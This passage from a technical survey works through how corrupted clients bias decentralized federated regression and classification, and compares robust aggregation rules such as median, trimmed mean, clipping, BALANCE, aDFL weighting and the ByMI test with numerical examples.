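| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 0.80 | 1.47 |

When one client in 100 is corrupted, corrupted features cause a squared error of 0.024, about five times the sampling error, while bit-flipping causes less than the sampling error. But bit-flipping causes the larger error once more than about 15% of clients are corrupted, and at 40% its error is more than four times that of feature corruption.

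The reason is again the curvature. Under bit-flipping and model-parameter corruption, every client has the same curvature, so the pooled estimate is a simple average and its squared error grows with ϱ². Clients with corrupted features have about 13 times the normal weight in the steep direction. The first few move the estimate most of the way to their own best parameter, and further ones add little error because that parameter is only 1.5 from θ0. Even if every client had corrupted features, the squared error would be only 2.2.

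Wu and colleagues show that, in general, for small ϱ, the squared bias of the pooled estimate is of the order of ϱ² times the squared length of the corrupted clients' average gradient bias. This expression is exact for the two corruptions of the responses. For the feature corruption, it gives 0.031 at ϱ = 0.01, close to the correct 0.024, but 3.1 instead of 0.63 at ϱ = 0.1.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel because only the average bias matters. A client whose responses are tripled has a bias of −2θ0 and would exactly offset one whose responses have the wrong sign. Feature shifts don't cancel this way, even when each client draws its own V, because the entries of V are always positive.

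### Feature shift that does no harm

The same shifted features, X̃ = 0.7X + V, cause no bias if the responses are generated from them, so that Y = X̃ᵀθ0 + ε. The residual at θ0 is then just the noise ε, which is unrelated to the features, so the gradient bias is E[−X̃ε] = 0 and the client would learn θ0.

If 10% of the clients are like this, the sampling error of the pooled estimate rises from 0.0050 to about 0.0052, because most directions now have less variation to learn from. The same 10% with the old responses gave a squared error of 0.63.

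Statisticians call this kind of heterogeneity covariate shift. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) defends ordinary maximum likelihood under such a shift, even with limited data. With normal noise, this method is least squares. The defence requires a well-specified model, one that can represent the true relation between features and response. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the standard consistency guarantee depends on this condition.

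When the model is misspecified, clients with different feature distributions can learn different parameters even if none of them is corrupted. Suppose the truth is y = x² on every client, but the clients fit a straight line through the origin, y = θx. A client whose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 learns θ = 0. If the mean is ½ instead, the client learns θ = E[x³]/E[x²] = 1.625/1.25 = 1.3. Neither client has a wrong observation, yet in a network each would appear corrupted when compared with the other. The 2023 paper argues that very large models come close to being well specified because they can represent so many relations, but this argument does not apply to linear regression.

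Even harmless shift has side effects. The client with matching responses has the same curvature of 13.1 as the one with old responses, so its own steps also diverge when α is above 0.15. At θ = 0, its expected gradient has a length of 18.6, compared with 3.2 for a client with standard features. The client's gradient becomes small only as the parameters approach θ0, where its typical length is 0.64, slightly less than the usual 0.7. A large gradient early in training is therefore weak evidence of corruption, but it is much stronger evidence if it persists when the parameters are near a good estimate.

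### What an intercept would change

An intercept, the constant that most regressions add to the prediction, would let the client with corrupted features correct for the shift directly. The client would learn from its own data an intercept of −6.1, coefficients of 1.22 for the relevant features and zero for the rest. The distance of its coefficients from θ0 would fall from 1.5 to 0.7. The remaining error is one of scale, since 0.7/0.573 = 1.22.

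This hardly helps the pooled estimate, because all clients share one intercept and its correct value for the normal clients is zero. At ϱ = 0.1, the pooled intercept is −0.23, and the squared error of the coefficients falls only from 0.63 to 0.57. The gradient bias grows slightly, from 17.5 to 18.2, because the intercept adds a component to the gradient.

Giving each client a separate intercept that it doesn't share would make a much larger difference. Subtracting each client's own averages from its features and responses before training has the same effect. Either change removes the shift and leaves only the wrong scale. At ϱ = 0.1, the relevant coefficients of the pooled estimate are then 1.013, and the squared error is about 0.002, less than the sampling error. Almost all the damage from this corruption therefore depends on clients skipping centring, an ordinary preparatory step in regression.

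Centring does nothing against bit-flipping or model-parameter corruption. The features and responses of those clients already average zero, so there is nothing to subtract.

### Label-flipping in classification

Much of the above also applies to classification, although a class label has no sign to flip. Softmax regression, the standard linear classifier, computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Its gradient depends on the difference between these probabilities and the recorded label. Changing a label from 3 to 6 therefore shifts the gradient by an amount that depends on the image's features but not on the current parameters. The curvature depends only on the features and the predicted probabilities, so at any given parameter values it is the same with right and wrong labels. In both respects, label-flipping resembles bit-flipping rather than feature corruption.

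Reversing a response of 10 in regression changes the gradient ten times as much as reversing a response of 1, and this change has no upper limit. In classification, one wrong label can change the gradient only by a limited amount for an image of a given size. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) rely on this limit in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, which analyzes training with a server. They assume that corrupted clients follow the protocol with clean features and wrong labels, and that the resulting gradients stay within a fixed distance of the correct average. They prove this bound for softmax regression and support it for neural networks with experiments, but a Byzantine client could break any such bound. When the bound holds, they find that plain averaging can do better than robust aggregation if the normal clients' data differ enough.

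Peng and colleagues also assume that wrong labels don't drastically change the noise in a client's gradient, because the features are clean. In regression, however, bit-flipping raises the typical noise of a client's gradient at θ0 from 0.7 to 4.6, because the residuals then contain twice the true signal.

A client training alone would learn different things depending on the rule for changing labels. If the rule swaps digits in pairs, such as 3 with 6, the client still learns to separate the digits well but gives them the wrong labels. If the client instead replaces each label with one of the other nine at random, it can learn only which digit an image does not show.

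As long as correct labels remain the most common, pooling changes the classifier's confidence but not its answers. Suppose 10% of the clients swap 3 and 6, all clients have similar images, and the correct classifier would be almost certain that a particular image is a 3. The pooled classifier assigns only about 90% probability to 3, and its loss on the image rises from almost zero to about 0.11. The parameters have moved, as they did in regression, but accuracy is unchanged because it measures only whether answers are right or wrong.

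For a neural network, the distance from the true parameter is not well defined. Exchanging two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the network's predictions, so there is no unique θ0. In their image experiments, Wu and colleagues therefore measure loss and accuracy on test images.

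## What theory says about averaging and robust aggregation over neighbours

Plain averaging gives each neighbour's parameters a fixed weight, regardless of their values. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Most of these rules have a guarantee against Byzantine clients, but it depends on assumptions about each client's neighbours that a real network may not meet. The figures below again use the regression of Wu and colleagues, with 100 clients, 100 observations per client and 50 features.

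### The bias that more data cannot remove

Wu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, under plain averaging, the mean squared error of the pooled estimate splits into a variance of order 1/N and a squared bias of order ϱ²‖b̄‖² if the corrupted fraction is small enough. Here N is the total number of observations and b̄ is the average gradient bias of the corrupted clients.

The second version of Wu and colleagues' paper, dated 3 December 2025, has ‖b̄‖ in the displayed theorem but ‖b̄‖² in the discussion below it. The square must be right, because doubling θ0 and every wrong parameter doubles both the gradient bias and the error of the pooled estimate, which quadruples the squared error. A later bound, on the error rather than its square, contains ϱ‖b̄‖ and so agrees with the squared form.

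The bias term doesn't depend on N. If each client had 10,000 observations instead of 100, the sampling error would fall from 0.005 to 0.00005, but bit-flipping on 10% of the clients would still cause a squared error of 0.40. For the bias to be negligible, ϱ² has to be much smaller than 1/N. With a single corrupted client, each client must therefore hold far fewer observations than there are clients. Wu and colleagues point out that hospitals are in the opposite position, since they are few and each may have many records.

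Proposition 1 shows that the clients end up near this biased estimate. After t rounds, their distance from it is at most of the order of the sum of two terms. The first is the starting distance multiplied by (1 − α(1 − ϱ)λ/8)^t, where α is the learning rate and λ is a lower limit on the curvature. This term vanishes as training goes on. The second is proportional to α plus the square root of the network's imbalance, and it remains. The result requires α and the imbalance to be small and the clients to start fairly close to the pooled estimate. In a circle network the imbalance is zero, so lowering the learning rate can bring the clients as close as one likes to the biased estimate.

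Both results assume that every client follows the protocol. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) note in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that a single Byzantine client can defeat averaging in the decentralized setting, as it can with a server, by driving all the normal clients to any position.

### A small error in the same direction every round

A client that follows the protocol sends the average it has received minus α times its own gradient, so the messages of two such clients with the same average differ only by α times the difference between their gradients. At θ0 with α = 0.01, the errors given earlier range from 0.02 under model-parameter corruption to 0.17 under out-of-distribution features, while θ0 has a length of 3.2.

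These errors do harm because they point in the same direction every round. The corrupted client reuses the same data, so bit-flipping keeps lowering the same ten coefficients, model-parameter corruption the same five, and out-of-distribution features all fifty. Under plain averaging, the whole network drifts until the normal clients' gradients grow large enough to balance these errors.

The differences between normal clients' messages are also proportional to α. Near θ0, each coordinate of a normal client's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.1, so each coordinate of its message has a standard deviation of 0.1α. The three corruptions shift the affected coordinates by 2α, α and about 2.5α, which is 20, 10 and about 25 standard deviations whatever the value of α. A rule that compares neighbours with one another can therefore pick out the corrupted clients at any learning rate, if the normal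 clients start from nearly the same average. A rule with a fixed threshold can miss them all when α is small.

### Median and trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the client sorts the values it received for each of the 50 parameters separately and takes the middle one. To compute the trimmed mean, it drops the b largest and b smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. *Phocas* (2018) requires b to be less than half the number of values. With five neighbours, b can be at most 2, and b = 2 leaves only the median.

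*BRIDGE* (2019) applies the trimmed mean to decentralized training. Each client trims its neighbours' parameters and then takes a gradient step on its own data. All normal clients are guaranteed to reach the same parameters, which approach the minimizer of the true expected loss as the amount of data grows. According to *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019), the network must be dense enough that b Byzantine clients cannot isolate any group of normal ones during the trimming, where b is typically a crude upper bound on the number of Byzantine clients.

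In *BRIDGE*, b is the number of Byzantine clients in the whole network, so if 20 of 100 clients are corrupted, each client needs at least 40 neighbours. With fewer, trimming 20 values at each end would leave nothing to average. Wu and colleagues' simulations use in-degrees of 5 and 30, so the guarantee covers neither when 20% of clients are corrupted. One can instead choose b for each neighbourhood, but then each client needs to know how many of its own neighbours are corrupted.

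The effect of the three corruptions is easiest to calculate when every client receives from all the others. Suppose that a fraction ϱ = 0.2 of the clients is corrupted and that all their values of a coordinate lie above the uncorrupted ones. Half of all values lie below the median, and these all come from the uncorrupted 80%, so 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the uncorrupted values lie below the median. If the uncorrupted values are normally distributed, the median is 0.32 standard deviations above their mean. If the corrupted values all lie below the uncorrupted ones instead, the median shifts by the same amount in the other direction.

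Each round therefore shifts every affected coordinate by 0.32 × 0.1α = 0.032α. The normal clients' gradients balance this shift when the coordinate is 0.032 away from its true value, which adds about 0.001 per coordinate to the squared error. Bit-flipping affects 10 coordinates, out-of-distribution features all 50 and model-parameter corruption 5. A trimmed mean that drops 20 values at each end removes all the corrupted values, but it also removes the 20 normal values at the opposite end, so the average of the remaining 60 is off by 0.42 standard deviations.

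| Squared error at ϱ = 0.2, apart from sampling error | Bit-flipping | Model-parameter corruption | Out-of-distribution features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 20 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| Median | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.051 |

Both rules remove most of the damage, and they change how the corruptions rank by harm. Once a false gradient is well outside the normal range, its size no longer matters, but the number of coordinates it affects does. Feature corruption is therefore the worst of the three for these rules, although bit-flipping does more harm to a plain average at this corrupted fraction. The median also has a sampling error of about 0.01, compared with 0.006 for the oracle estimator.

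Unlike the bias of plain averaging, the shift of the median shrinks as clients collect more data. With 10,000 observations each, the normal values would lie ten times closer together and the median could move only a tenth as far. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) records general bounds of this kind, which Yin and co-authors proved for gradients sent to a server. For p parameters, the error of the median is at most of order

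ϱ√(p/n) + p/√(nM) + √p/n,

and the error of the trimmed mean is at most of order ϱp/√n + p/√(nM). The corruption enters through the first term in each case, and 1/√n multiplies it. With ϱ = 0.2, p = 50 and n = 100, this term for the median is 0.14. The shift calculated above for feature corruption has a total length of 0.23, which is of the same order.

### When most neighbours are corrupted

As noted earlier, a median can fail for a client that has mostly corrupted neighbours. If each neighbour is corrupted independently with probability ϱ, the probability that at least three of five are corrupted is

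10ϱ³(1 − ϱ)² + 5ϱ⁴(1 − ϱ) + ϱ⁵.

The chance of a corrupted majority is then about 6% at ϱ = 0.2 and 32% at ϱ = 0.4. (The 5.5% given earlier is for exactly 20 corrupted clients among 100.) At ϱ = 0.4, even a client with 30 neighbours has about a 10% chance of a corrupted majority.

A trimmed mean that discards fewer values than the median is more likely to fail. With b = 1 and five neighbours, two corrupted neighbours are enough to cause failure, because trimming removes only one of them. At ϱ = 0.2, 26% of clients have at least two corrupted neighbours. Under bit-flipping, the remaining corrupted value is one of three in the average and shifts it by 0.67α in each affected coordinate, about 20 times as far as the median moved in the fully connected network.

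A normal client with a corrupted majority among its neighbours also spreads the corruption. Its median is a corrupted value, and its own gradient corrects only a small fraction of the error, roughly α, so it sends out a displaced value that its neighbours cannot tell from a corrupted client's. At ϱ = 0.2 and D = 5, the share of clients that send displaced values rises from 20% to about 25% after one round, and the chance that a client has a displaced majority rises from 6% to about 10%. Every normal client's gradient counteracts this spread, but only gradually.

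### Clipping around one's own model

ClippedGossip, the rule of He and colleagues, doesn't require a normal majority. Each client takes its own parameters as the centre and limits how far any one neighbour can move them. After the gradient step, client i replaces its parameters θ_i by

Σ_j w_ij [θ_i + clip(θ_j − θ_i)],

where clip leaves a difference alone if its length is at most τ_i and otherwise shortens it to τ_i. A neighbour with weight w_ij can then move client i by no more than w_ij τ_i per round, whatever it sends. Corrupted neighbours that hold 60% of the weight can still do more harm than a few could, but their influence has a limit.

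The guarantee depends on three quantities. The first, δ, is the largest total weight that any normal client gives its corrupted neighbours. The heterogeneity ζ² is the mean squared distance of normal clients' gradients from their average. The third is the spectral gap γ, and each round of averaging removes at least a share γ of the normal clients' disagreement. The gap is zero if removing the corrupted clients would split the normal ones into separate groups, a case that He and colleagues exclude by assumption. If δ is at most of order γ², the normal clients reach a point where the squared gradient of their shared loss is of order δζ²/γ² or smaller.

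This limit would be zero if the normal clients were identical. In the regression, however, each client reuses the same 100 observations every round, so sampling noise never averages out and acts like heterogeneity with ζ² = 50/100 = 0.5. With full connection (γ = 1) and δ = 0.2, the bound is of order 0.1.

The proof also prescribes a value for the radius τ_i, which depends on the distances between client i and its normal neighbours and on the weight of the corrupted ones. Gaucher and colleagues object that a client cannot calculate this value because it does not know which neighbours are normal. They add that the method is sensitive to the radius and that He and colleagues' experiments rely on a rule of thumb. The rule sets the radius from the distances to the closest neighbours. He and colleagues report that it gives values slightly below the theoretical one and works well in all their tests.

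In the fully connected example at ϱ = 0.2, the theoretical clipping radius is about 2α. A normal neighbour's message is typically α away and passes unchanged. A message with model-parameter corruption is about 2.9α away, one with bit-flipping 7.8α and one with feature corruption 17.7α. The client clips all three to 2α, which makes the corruptions nearly equal in strength. The resulting squared errors are about 0.09, 0.10 and 0.16 respectively, close to the bound of order 0.1. Clipping reduces the error from bit-flipping from 1.6 under a plain average to about 0.10, but it only halves the error from model-parameter corruption.

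The median did better in this example because the normal clients differ only by symmetric noise, an assumption the clipping guarantee doesn't make. A smaller clipping radius would further reduce the corrupted clients' pull, but it would also weaken the pull of normal neighbours. Each normal client's gradient pulls it by about 0.7α per round towards the best fit to its own 100 observations, which is a poor estimate. If the neighbours' pull is too weak to outweigh this, every client drifts towards its own estimate.

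Gaucher and colleagues propose a version of clipping with a radius that clients can compute. They prove tight bounds for it, but only for the task of agreeing on an average of fixed numbers, and they leave training in general as an open problem.

### Discarding distant neighbours

Clipping still lets every neighbour have some influence. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, Yang and Ghaderi (2024) have each client first remove some of its neighbours' values, then clip the rest by projecting them onto a sphere of suitably chosen radius around its own value. They prove convergence to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, even when normal clients have different data.

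The effect of a filter that removes the most distant values depends on the stage of training. Near θ0, it would remove feature corruption first and model-parameter corruption last. The order is different at the start of training, at θ = 0. After one step from there, two normal clients are about 3.3α apart because of sampling noise, and a client with corrupted features is no further from them than that. A normal client whose responses match its shifted features is about 17α away. A distance filter would therefore remove this client at the start of training and keep the one with corrupted features.

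BALANCE, from Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, relies on filtering alone. In round t of T, each client does the following:

1. It trains on its own data to get θ_i and exchanges the result with its neighbours.
2. It accepts neighbour j's parameters only if ‖θ_i − θ_j‖ ≤ c·exp(−κt/T)·‖θ_i‖.
3. It averages the accepted parameters and mixes this average with θ_i.

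In the experiments, c is 0.3, κ is 1 and the client gives its own parameters half the weight. The client doesn't need to know how many neighbours are malicious. The theorems assume that the normal clients have identically distributed data and would stay connected to one another if the malicious ones were removed. According to them, every normal client approaches a neighbourhood of the best parameters at the same rate as without an attack.

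For a strongly convex loss, such as the one in the regression, the theorem's bound on the excess loss remaining in that neighbourhood contains the term cGR/(λα) when the client's own weight is one half. Here G and R are upper limits on the lengths of a normal client's gradient and parameters, and λ is the smallest curvature. In the regression, if training starts from zero, G and R are both at least √10 and λ is 1, so with c = 0.3 the term is at least 3/α. The theorem requires α to be at most 0.25, so the bound is at least 12, while the excess loss before any training, at θ = 0, is only 5. The bound is therefore not useful here unless c is much smaller than 0.3.

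The threshold is proportional to the length of the client's own parameters, so the starting point has a large effect. If all clients start from zero and take one gradient step per round, the threshold after the first step is about 1.2α, while normal clients are 3.3α apart, so they all reject one another. They would still do so after fitting only their own data, because they end up about 1.4 apart, while the threshold for parameters of length 3.3 is at most 1.0.

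If the clients instead start together near θ0, the filter is too loose. The threshold falls from about 0.95 to 0.35 during training. With α = 0.01, the typical distance of a corrupted client's message is roughly 0.15 under bit-flipping, 0.06 under model-parameter corruption and 0.3 under feature corruption. These distances are larger than the earlier figures because they include noise and because a client that keeps half of its own model accumulates some of its error. They are still below the threshold, so the client accepts the corrupted messages and BALANCE does no better than plain averaging. Fang and colleagues designed the rule for a deliberate attacker who wants to move the model quickly and therefore has to send something further away.

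Fang and colleagues also compare BALANCE with ClippedGossip, but describe its rule differently from He and colleagues, who proposed it. They write that the client limits the length of each received model to that of its own, whereas the original rule limits the difference between the two models. Because −θ and θ have the same length, a client that sends −θ in place of θ would pass the length test, but the original rule would clip it.

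### When normal clients look corrupted

All these rules treat distance from other clients as a sign of corruption, but a normal client with unusual data can be just as far away. Suppose that 80 clients report 0 as their best value for a single parameter, 20 report 1, and the goal is to average the values of the normal clients. The right answer is 0.2 if all the clients are normal and 0 if the 20 are corrupted. The messages are the same in both cases, so any algorithm must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them.

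For a general corrupted fraction ϱ, the same argument shows that the squared error in the worse case is at least ϱζ²/(4(1 − ϱ)), where ζ² is the heterogeneity when all clients are normal. In the example, ζ² is 0.16, so the bound is 0.01, or 0.1². For a fully connected network, He and colleagues' guarantee has the same form, a multiple of δζ². They report that the best method they know of for training with a server has a limit of the same order. No aggregation rule can remove this limit without further assumptions about the clients.

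There are two ways around it. Wu and colleagues define a normal client more strictly, which rules out the first case in the example because 20 normal clients cannot then have a different best value. He and colleagues mention the other way, which is to use a model flexible enough that a single set of parameters fits every normal client's data. In both cases, with enough data, the normal clients' gradients are all zero at the solution.

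Heterogeneity can make a robust rule fail even when no client is corrupted. In the example, the median is 0 whether or not the 20 clients are corrupted, and if they are not, it ignores a fifth of the legitimate data. The problem is worse when similar clients are neighbours. Suppose two large groups are joined by a single link, and the best value is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The client at the first group's end of the link receives many zeros and a single 1, so the median ignores the 1 and no information passes between the groups. He and colleagues trained image classifiers on such a network without attackers, with different digits in each group. Models trained with the trimmed mean and two other robust rules never learned the other group's digits. Models trained with clipping did, because clipping shortens an unusual message without discarding it.

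### Sparse networks

He and colleagues' bound has the square of the spectral gap, γ, in its denominator, so poor connections amplify both heterogeneity and corruption. In their two-group network, γ is 0.0154, so a round of averaging may remove as little as 1.5% of the disagreement. The corrupted clients' weight, δ, must be at most of order γ², which is about 0.0002 in this network. Adding one random link between the groups raises γ to 0.0286 and reduces the bound by a factor of about 3.4. He and colleagues consider a network with γ = 0.35 and 10% corrupted weight to be safe.

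These limits apply to Byzantine clients, which can exploit a weak link. In what He and colleagues call a dissensus attack, the attacker calculates how far a client's normal neighbours are about to move it, then sends a value that moves it back at least as far. The groups on either side of the link then never agree. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx) derives an upper bound on the number of adversaries that decentralized algorithms can tolerate, and gives a practical rule, CS+, that comes close to it.

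A client that follows the protocol on bad data can't do this, nor can it impersonate a whole group, as the two-group impossibility proof requires, because it doesn't know its neighbours' normal values and sends them all the same message. It is even useful in a sparse network, because most of what it sends is the average of what it has received. If the only link between two groups passes through a client with reversed responses, its message with α = 0.01 is the average of both groups' parameters with an error of about 0.06. A filter that removes this client disconnects the two groups, but the guarantees for clipping and for BALANCE require the normal clients to be connected. This is a reason to correct the client's gradient step and leave its averaging unchanged, as Wu and colleagues do by lowering the learning rate of suspicious clients.

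## Methods that weight or test each client by its gradient

The rules in the previous section compare the parameters that neighbours send, which differ little when the learning rate α is small. Gradients don't shrink with α, and three recent methods weight or test each client by its gradient instead. In adaptive decentralized federated learning (aDFL), from Wu and colleagues, each client sets its step size from its own gradient. ByMI, from Qian and colleagues, is a statistical test that a server applies to its machines' gradients. A 2026 method lets clients apply a similar test to their neighbours without a server. The calculations below use the same regression as before.

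### Smaller steps for suspicious clients

aDFL leaves the averaging unchanged and multiplies each client's gradient step by a weight ω_m between 0 and 1:

θ(t+1, m) = θ̃(t, m) − α ω_m ∇L_m(θ̃(t, m))

A client with weight 0 only passes on the average of what it receives. Ideally, every normal client would have weight 1 and every corrupted client weight 0. Since no one knows which clients are corrupted, the method estimates the weights in two stages:

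1. Each client obtains an initial estimate θ_init, for example by plain decentralized training.
2. Client m computes its gradient at its own initial estimate and sets ω_m = exp(−λ‖∇L_m(θ_init)‖), where λ is a tuning parameter. Training then continues from the initial estimate with this weight.

Near θ0, a normal client's gradient is mostly noise, while a corrupted client's gradient has a large norm because of its bias, so the corrupted client gets a smaller weight. In the multi-stage version, the resulting estimate becomes the new initial estimate, and the clients compute their weights again.

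The three-client example from the first section shows the effect. The best value is 2 for clients 1 and 2, and −2 for client 3, whose responses have the wrong sign. With λ = 1 and a small learning rate, the stages are as follows.

| Estimate after | Value | Weight of clients 1 and 2 there | Weight of client 3 there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| First weighted stage | 1.53 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
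| Second weighted stage | 1.91 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Third weighted stage | 1.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The estimate stops just short of 2 because client 3 keeps a weight of about exp(−4), or 0.018, no matter how many stages follow. A larger λ would bring the estimate closer to 2 but would also shrink the weights of clients 1 and 2 in the first stage and slow training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the clients exchange messages to find the largest weight in the network and then all divide their weights by it.

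### What the oracle theorem requires

Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues holds for any fixed weights. If training starts close enough to the oracle estimator, the clients end up at a typical distance from it of at most the order of

(1/ω_G) [(α + s)(1/√n + √ϱ) + ϱω_A + Δ/√N].

Here ω_G is the sum of the normal clients' weights divided by M, ω_A is the typical weight of a corrupted client, Δ is the typical distance of the weights from their ideal values, and s is the square root of the network's imbalance. To match the oracle estimator's accuracy, this expression has to be much smaller than 1/√N, which is 0.01 in the regression.

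The first term doesn't depend on how well the weights separate the clients. In a circle network s is zero, so a small enough α makes the term negligible. If each client picks five sources at random, s is about 0.44, and at ϱ = 0.1 the term is about 0.18. The bound is only an upper limit, so the method may still have the oracle property on such a network, but the bound doesn't establish it.

Theorem 3 covers the weights that aDFL computes when it starts from plain training. It assumes that the corrupted fraction tends to zero as the data grow, and that λ lies between orders log N and √n M^(−1/8). The lower limit makes λ large enough to push the corrupted clients' weights down to about 1/√N, and the upper limit keeps it small enough that ordinary noise doesn't do the same to the normal clients. If λ times the error of the initial estimate also tends to zero, aDFL matches the oracle estimator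 with probability tending to one. The bound on the probability of failure shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/log N.

At the paper's sample sizes, the lower limit on λ, log N, is 9.2 and the upper limit, √n M^(−1/8), is 5.6, so taken literally the range is empty. With 100 clients, it would contain any values only with about 350 or more observations per client. But the theorem allows unspecified constants in both limits, and they matter a great deal here, because doubling the loss doubles every gradient and halves the λ that gives the same weights, without changing either limit.

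A corrupted client's weight falls to 0.01 or below when λ is at least 4.6 divided by the length of its gradient. With an accurate initial estimate, the shortest of these gradients has a length of about 2.8, under model-parameter corruption, so λ = 1.6 is roughly enough for all three corruptions. At λ = 2, a normal client has a weight of about 0.24 and a client with model-parameter corruption has a weight of 0.003. A suitable λ therefore exists for these corruptions, but this is due to their large biases and does not follow from the theorem's range.

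### Starting from a contaminated estimate

Plain training doesn't give an accurate initial estimate when many clients are corrupted. It ends near the point where the clients' gradients sum to zero, so the corrupted clients' gradients cancel those of the normal clients. If a fraction ϱ of clients is corrupted and all have the same fault, the norm of a corrupted client's expected gradient is (1 − ϱ)/ϱ times that of a normal client. This ratio is 9 at ϱ = 0.1, 4 at ϱ = 0.2 and only 1.5 at ϱ = 0.4. It is the same for all three corruptions, however large their biases at θ0.

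However, the weights depend on the difference between the lengths, not their ratio. The next table gives the typical length for a normal client, then for a corrupted one, with sampling noise included.

| Corrupted fraction ϱ | Bit-flipping | Model-parameter corruption | Out-of-distribution features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 and 7.0 | 0.8 and 2.6 | 1.2 and 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 and 6.3 | 0.9 and 2.3 | 1.4 and 4.4 |
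| 0.4 | 3.2 and 4.7 | 1.3 and 1.8 | 1.6 and 2.3 |

Model-parameter corruption at ϱ = 0.4 is the hardest case in the table. With λ = 2, a corrupted client still gets 38% of a normal client's weight, so the corrupted clients' share of the total weight falls only from 40% to 20%. The next estimate is then about as good as plain training with 20% corrupted clients, and the gap between normal and corrupted clients' gradients widens. Based on these typical gradient lengths, the share falls to about 4% after a second stage and 1% after a third. Repeating the weighting therefore removes most of the corrupted clients' influence in a case that Theorem 3 doesn't cover, as long as fewer than half the clients are corrupted.

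With bit-flipping at ϱ = 0.4, normal and corrupted clients are easy to separate, but a normal client's weight is only exp(−6.4), or 0.0017. So without rescaling, the first weighted stage would take about 600 times as many rounds.

To handle contamination, Wu and colleagues start from a robust estimate instead of one produced by plain training. Their Corollary 1 allows any corrupted fraction below one half if the clients' initial estimates are accurate and nearly identical. In a fully connected network at ϱ = 0.2, the median would meet the accuracy requirement reasonably well. Its error has length at most 0.23 under any of the three corruptions, so λ times that length is below ½ at λ = 2.

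This answer weakens one of the paper's main claims, that aDFL needs neither a large number of normal neighbours nor prior knowledge of reliable clients. The claim holds when the initial estimate comes from plain training, but then the theorem requires the fraction of corrupted clients to approach zero. If the estimate comes from a median, most of each client's neighbours must be normal, which isn't guaranteed in a sparse network.

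The clients' initial estimates must also be nearly identical, which is hard to achieve. Condition 7 requires λ times their mean squared distance from their average to be much smaller than 1/N², which is 10⁻⁸ in the regression. Noise in the last gradient step alone leaves normal clients at a squared distance of about 0.5α², where α is the learning rate, so at λ = 2 the learning rate would have to be well below 0.0001. Wu and colleagues suggest plain training with a very small learning rate, or gradient tracking, an algorithm that brings clients to exact agreement on a balanced network, but neither protects against corrupted data.

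The method works only if the clients' estimates agree to some extent, because each client measures its gradient at its own estimate. A corrupted client that had trained alone would hold the parameter that minimizes its own loss, where its gradient is zero, and would receive the maximum weight of 1.

In practice, Wu and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one whose model best predicts held-out data. This avoids relying on the theorem's range, but a corrupted client's held-out data are corrupted too. If the score averages the squared prediction error over all clients, the best-scoring model is close to the pooled estimate, which favours λ = 0. The median of the clients' scores would be a safer criterion when corrupted clients are a minority.

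### Errors that a gradient's length can hide

Wu and colleagues' theorems assume a minimum gradient bias (Condition 6), which excludes some corruptions large enough to matter. Suppose 20% of the clients have data in which a single coefficient is wrong by 0.5. Their gradient at θ0 has a typical length of 0.94, compared with 0.71 for a normal client. With λ = 2 and repeated stages, their share of the total weight falls only from 20% to about 15%. These clients then add about 0.006 to the squared error from sampling, roughly doubling the total.

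This fault is hard to find only because the length combines noise from all 50 coordinates. In the one affected coordinate, the bias is five times the standard deviation of a normal client's gradient. A coordinate-wise median would limit its effect, provided most neighbours are normal.

A normal client can also have a long gradient. Suppose 10% of clients have reversed responses and one normal client has the shifted features described earlier, with responses that match them. At the plain initial estimate, this client's gradient has a length of about 3.8, compared with 1.1 for the other normal clients and 7.0 for the corrupted ones. At λ = 2, it gets less than 1% of an ordinary client's weight. It regains its weight in a later stage, once the estimate is close to θ0. A normal client whose features are twice as large doesn't recover, because the noise in its gradient is also twice as large.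 It keeps about a quarter of the usual weight, although its data are the most informative. Giving such normal clients less weight causes no bias, but the network uses their data less efficiently.

The more serious limit is that each client applies its own weight, so a Byzantine client can ignore it. The method also doesn't help against a faulty transmitter. If a client's data are sound but its messages have the wrong sign, its gradient is small, so its weight is high, and it sends −θ every round. Wu and colleagues say that extending aDFL beyond noisy or poisoned data needs further study. They also note that clients have to communicate every round and that the analysis assumes bounded gradients.

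### A score that is symmetric for normal machines

ByMI leaves the decision to someone other than the machine under test. A server that holds its own data and cannot be corrupted sends the same θ to every machine, and then:

1. Each machine splits its data at random into two halves and sends the gradient of each half, g₁ and g₂.
2. The server computes a robust average ĝ of all the first-half gradients.
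3. It gives machine j the score W_j = (g₁ − ĝ)ᵀ Ω (g₂ − ĝ), where Ω is a matrix that rescales the coordinates or selects a direction.
4. It finds the smallest threshold L at which (1 + the number of scores at or below −L), divided by the number of scores at or above L, is no more than a target α, and flags every machine that scores at least L.

(This α is a target error rate, not the learning rate.)

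The score works because the two halves are independent. On a normal machine, the noise in g₁ has no relation to the noise in g₂, so their product is as likely to be negative as positive. On a corrupted machine, both halves have the same bias, which makes the product positive. In the regression, if θ is close to θ0 and Ω is the identity matrix, a normal machine's score has a standard deviation of 0.14. A corrupted machine's average score is 5 under model-parameter corruption, 40 under bit-flipping and about 300 under feature corruption. The test is weaker at θ = 0, where the standard deviation is 1.6 and corrupted features alone would produce an average score of only 0.9.

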